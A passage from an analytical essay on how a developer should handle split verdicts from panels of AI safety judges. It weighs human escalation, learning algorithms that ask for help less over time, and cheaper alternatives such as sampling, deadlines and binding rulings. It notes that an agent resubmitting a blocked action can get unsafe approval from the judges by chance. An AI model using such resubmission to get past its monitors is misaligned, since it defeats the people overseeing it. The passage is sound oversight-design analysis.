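Blocking is better for the developer than escalating unless the reviewer catches at least 89% of the unsafe actions. At the testers' catch rate, escalation costs about as much as allowing everything.

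That comparison is probably too harsh. Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command among routine ones, whereas a reviewer who receives a split knows that some judges objected. A split could therefore serve as a warning, like the visible failures in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. But reviewers will heed that warning less if they learn that most splits are harmless, and in this example more than 92% are.

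### Whether a null leads to useful deliberation

Debian's developers took nine weeks to rewrite a rejected proposal and pass a better one. Nobody can deliberate that long over each of 256,000 cases a day. A large hospital system is a better test of what happens when people must decide quickly.

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a Shanghai hospital where software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024. For medium-severity warnings, the physician had to change the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it. If a pharmacist was online, they then reviewed the reason.

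Pharmacists reviewed 1,384 prescriptions and objected to 220, and physicians accepted 160 of those objections. So a pharmacist's objection often changed the physician's decision, as someone who favours a null outcome would hope. But pharmacists reviewed only 1.1% of the flagged prescriptions. Physicians wrote a reason for 25,844 of them, and the hospital issued 97% of these. Some of those reasons were surely good, but physicians can also start filling in a reason box without much thought.

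Deliberation over one case would be easier to afford if the answer also settled later ones.

### Algorithms that ask for help less over time

Some learning algorithms have a mathematical guarantee of this kind. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an agent that learns to act as a particular person would. It keeps a set of plausible models of that person and asks for help when they disagree. Suppose two models remain:

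| | Delete the database | Keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1's prediction | 70% | 30% |
| Model 2's prediction | 40% | 60% |
| Lower of the two | 40% | 30% |

The agent deletes the database with probability 40%, keeps it with probability 30%, and asks the person with probability 30%. If the models agreed exactly, it would never ask.

Let θ be the probability of asking at each step. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

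|*A*| × α⁻³ × (24/*w* + 12),

where |*A*| is the number of possible actions and *w* is the weight that the agent first gives to the correct model. The setting α determines how unlikely a model must become before the agent ignores it. Because the sum is finite, the agent cannot keep asking at any fixed rate forever. It may still ask infinitely often, but the bound implies that the number of questions grows no faster than the two-thirds power of the number of steps. When the number of steps grows a thousandfold, the limit on questions grows a hundredfold.

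In a toy example, an agent learning to choose restaurants for three fussy travellers asked about 487 questions in 32,768 steps. A traveller wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of those steps, so the agent asked about 4% of the time when there was something to decide. The theorem proves that questions eventually become rarer, but its limit for this example is around 10⁵⁰, which is far too high for developers to use in planning staffing.

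The proof assumes that one of the agent's models describes the person exactly, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. If every model has the same flaw, they may all make the same wrong prediction, and the agent won't ask.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that must avoid irreparable mistakes. The agent asks a mentor for help occasionally at random, and whenever it is considering an action that the mentor has not chosen in a similar enough case. It therefore asks mainly because a case is unfamiliar, not because models disagree.

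They first prove that, in general, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The proof divides the possible cases into many groups, so that the agent learns nothing about one group from an answer about another. It has to guess in groups it has never asked about, and over enough steps the wrong guesses add up.

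The positive result also requires that the mentor follow one fixed policy from a known class simple enough to learn, and that what is safe in one case be nearly as safe in a similar one. Under these assumptions, the agent's risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help approaches zero.

How quickly the rate falls depends on *n*, the number of features that describe a case. Apart from logarithmic factors, the limit on questions in *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). To halve the limit on the rate of asking, the number of decisions has to grow by this much:

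| Features | Growth in decisions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64 times |
| 2 | 1,024 times |
| 5 | about 4 million times |
| 10 | about 4 trillion times |

In practice, an agent may need to ask far fewer questions than the limit allows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to settings where an action can permanently change what the agent faces later, and the rate of asking still falls to zero.

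### Disagreements that answers don't settle

These guarantees suit disagreements about facts. If judges split because they don't know who owns a database, one answer can settle every later question about that database. A register of owners might prevent the splits.

Disagreements about values are harder. Suppose two reviewers work alternate shifts, and one always approves deleting old databases without backups while the other always refuses. Both know the same facts but tolerate different levels of risk. This pair violates an assumption of Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model, in which a fixed mentor always gives the same answer to the same case.

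Cohen and colleagues allow a person's choices to be random, so if the agent can't tell who is on duty, it may learn that "the person" approves half the time. Once its models agree on that, it stops asking and deletes half of the databases, even though nobody has settled the disagreement.

A developer can look for disagreements of this kind by separately giving two reviewers the same case and information. If they still disagree after checking the facts, the developer should ask someone with authority to set a rule.

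### Ways to reduce the load

A developer has several alternatives to sending every split to a person. For a million decisions a day, with the same five judges, perfect reviewers and three minutes per case, they compare as follows:

| Treatment of splits | Hours of review a day | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate all of them | 12,800 | reviewers' time |
| Follow the majority in low-stakes cases, if these are 90% of the total | 1,280 | accuracy: about 46,000 more low-stakes errors |
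| Vote up to three times before escalating | 839 | accuracy: about 2,200 more errors |
| Escalate a random 5% | 640 | review of the other 243,200 splits |
| Escalate with a deadline and a final default | as many as reviewers have | human judgement when the queue is long |
| Make rulings that bind later cases | depends on how often the same question recurs | attention to each case's details |

The most obvious way to save reviewers' time is to lower the thresholds for low-stakes cases. In this example, that is worthwhile if an average low-stakes error does less harm than the loss of 15 minutes of a reviewer's time. Claude Code's automatic mode already sorts actions by risk. It lets the agent read files and edit the user's project freely, because the user can undo the edits, and sends riskier actions to the classifier.

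People may define "low-stakes" too broadly. Anthropic found that 5% of active command-line users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed programs such as Python that can do almost anything a shell command can. The automatic mode ignores such rules. Low-level warnings can also waste attention. In the Shanghai hospital, the mildest alerts, which physicians could ignore, stopped only 1% of the prescriptions they flagged, while mandatory alerts stopped 97%.

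Voting again saves time only if the votes are independent, but the same models will often split the same way. A limit on repeat votes is still useful because it stops an agent from resubmitting an action until the judges approve it by chance. Under the same assumptions, the judges have a 0.7% chance of approving an unsafe action in one vote, but a 12.6% chance of approving it at least once in 20 votes. Anthropic explains that Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if no user is available. A strict limit can also end a harmless task after a few false alarms.

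A deadline keeps the queue from growing forever, but the default then decides whatever the reviewers don't reach. At the Shanghai hospital, if a pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds, the system issued the prescription. This time limit ran out in 295 of the 1,384 reviews, or 21%. In the earlier queue, with a null rate of 25.6%, at least 61% of escalated cases would end in the default. (Debian's limit on discussion is safer in this respect, because it leads to a vote.)

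Sampling is better for measuring a panel than for protecting individual users. Reviewing 1,000 random 3–2 splits takes 50 hours and, if the majority is wrong 20% of the time, estimates that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. The sample should include unanimous verdicts too, since judges can share a mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends auditing some of the cases in which a reviewer agreed with the system, and having reviewers form their own judgement before seeing the system's recommendation. For a panel, the second practice would mean hiding the votes at first, so reviewers would take longer to find the point in dispute.

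Binding rulings offer the most lasting reduction in reviewers' work, because one careful discussion can replace thousands of hurried ones. In April 2024, the Shanghai hospital's pharmacists revised the dosage rule for a nasal spray given to children. The software had been flagging two to four of these prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, flagged prescriptions for the spray made up 37% of all the prescriptions the system stopped, and physicians changed or withdrew 85% of those for the spray.

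A mistaken ruling can also cause the same error thousands of times. If a reviewer rules that agents may delete any database that nobody has used for 90 days, the panel will stop splitting over such databases, and agents could delete one that the finance team opens once a year.
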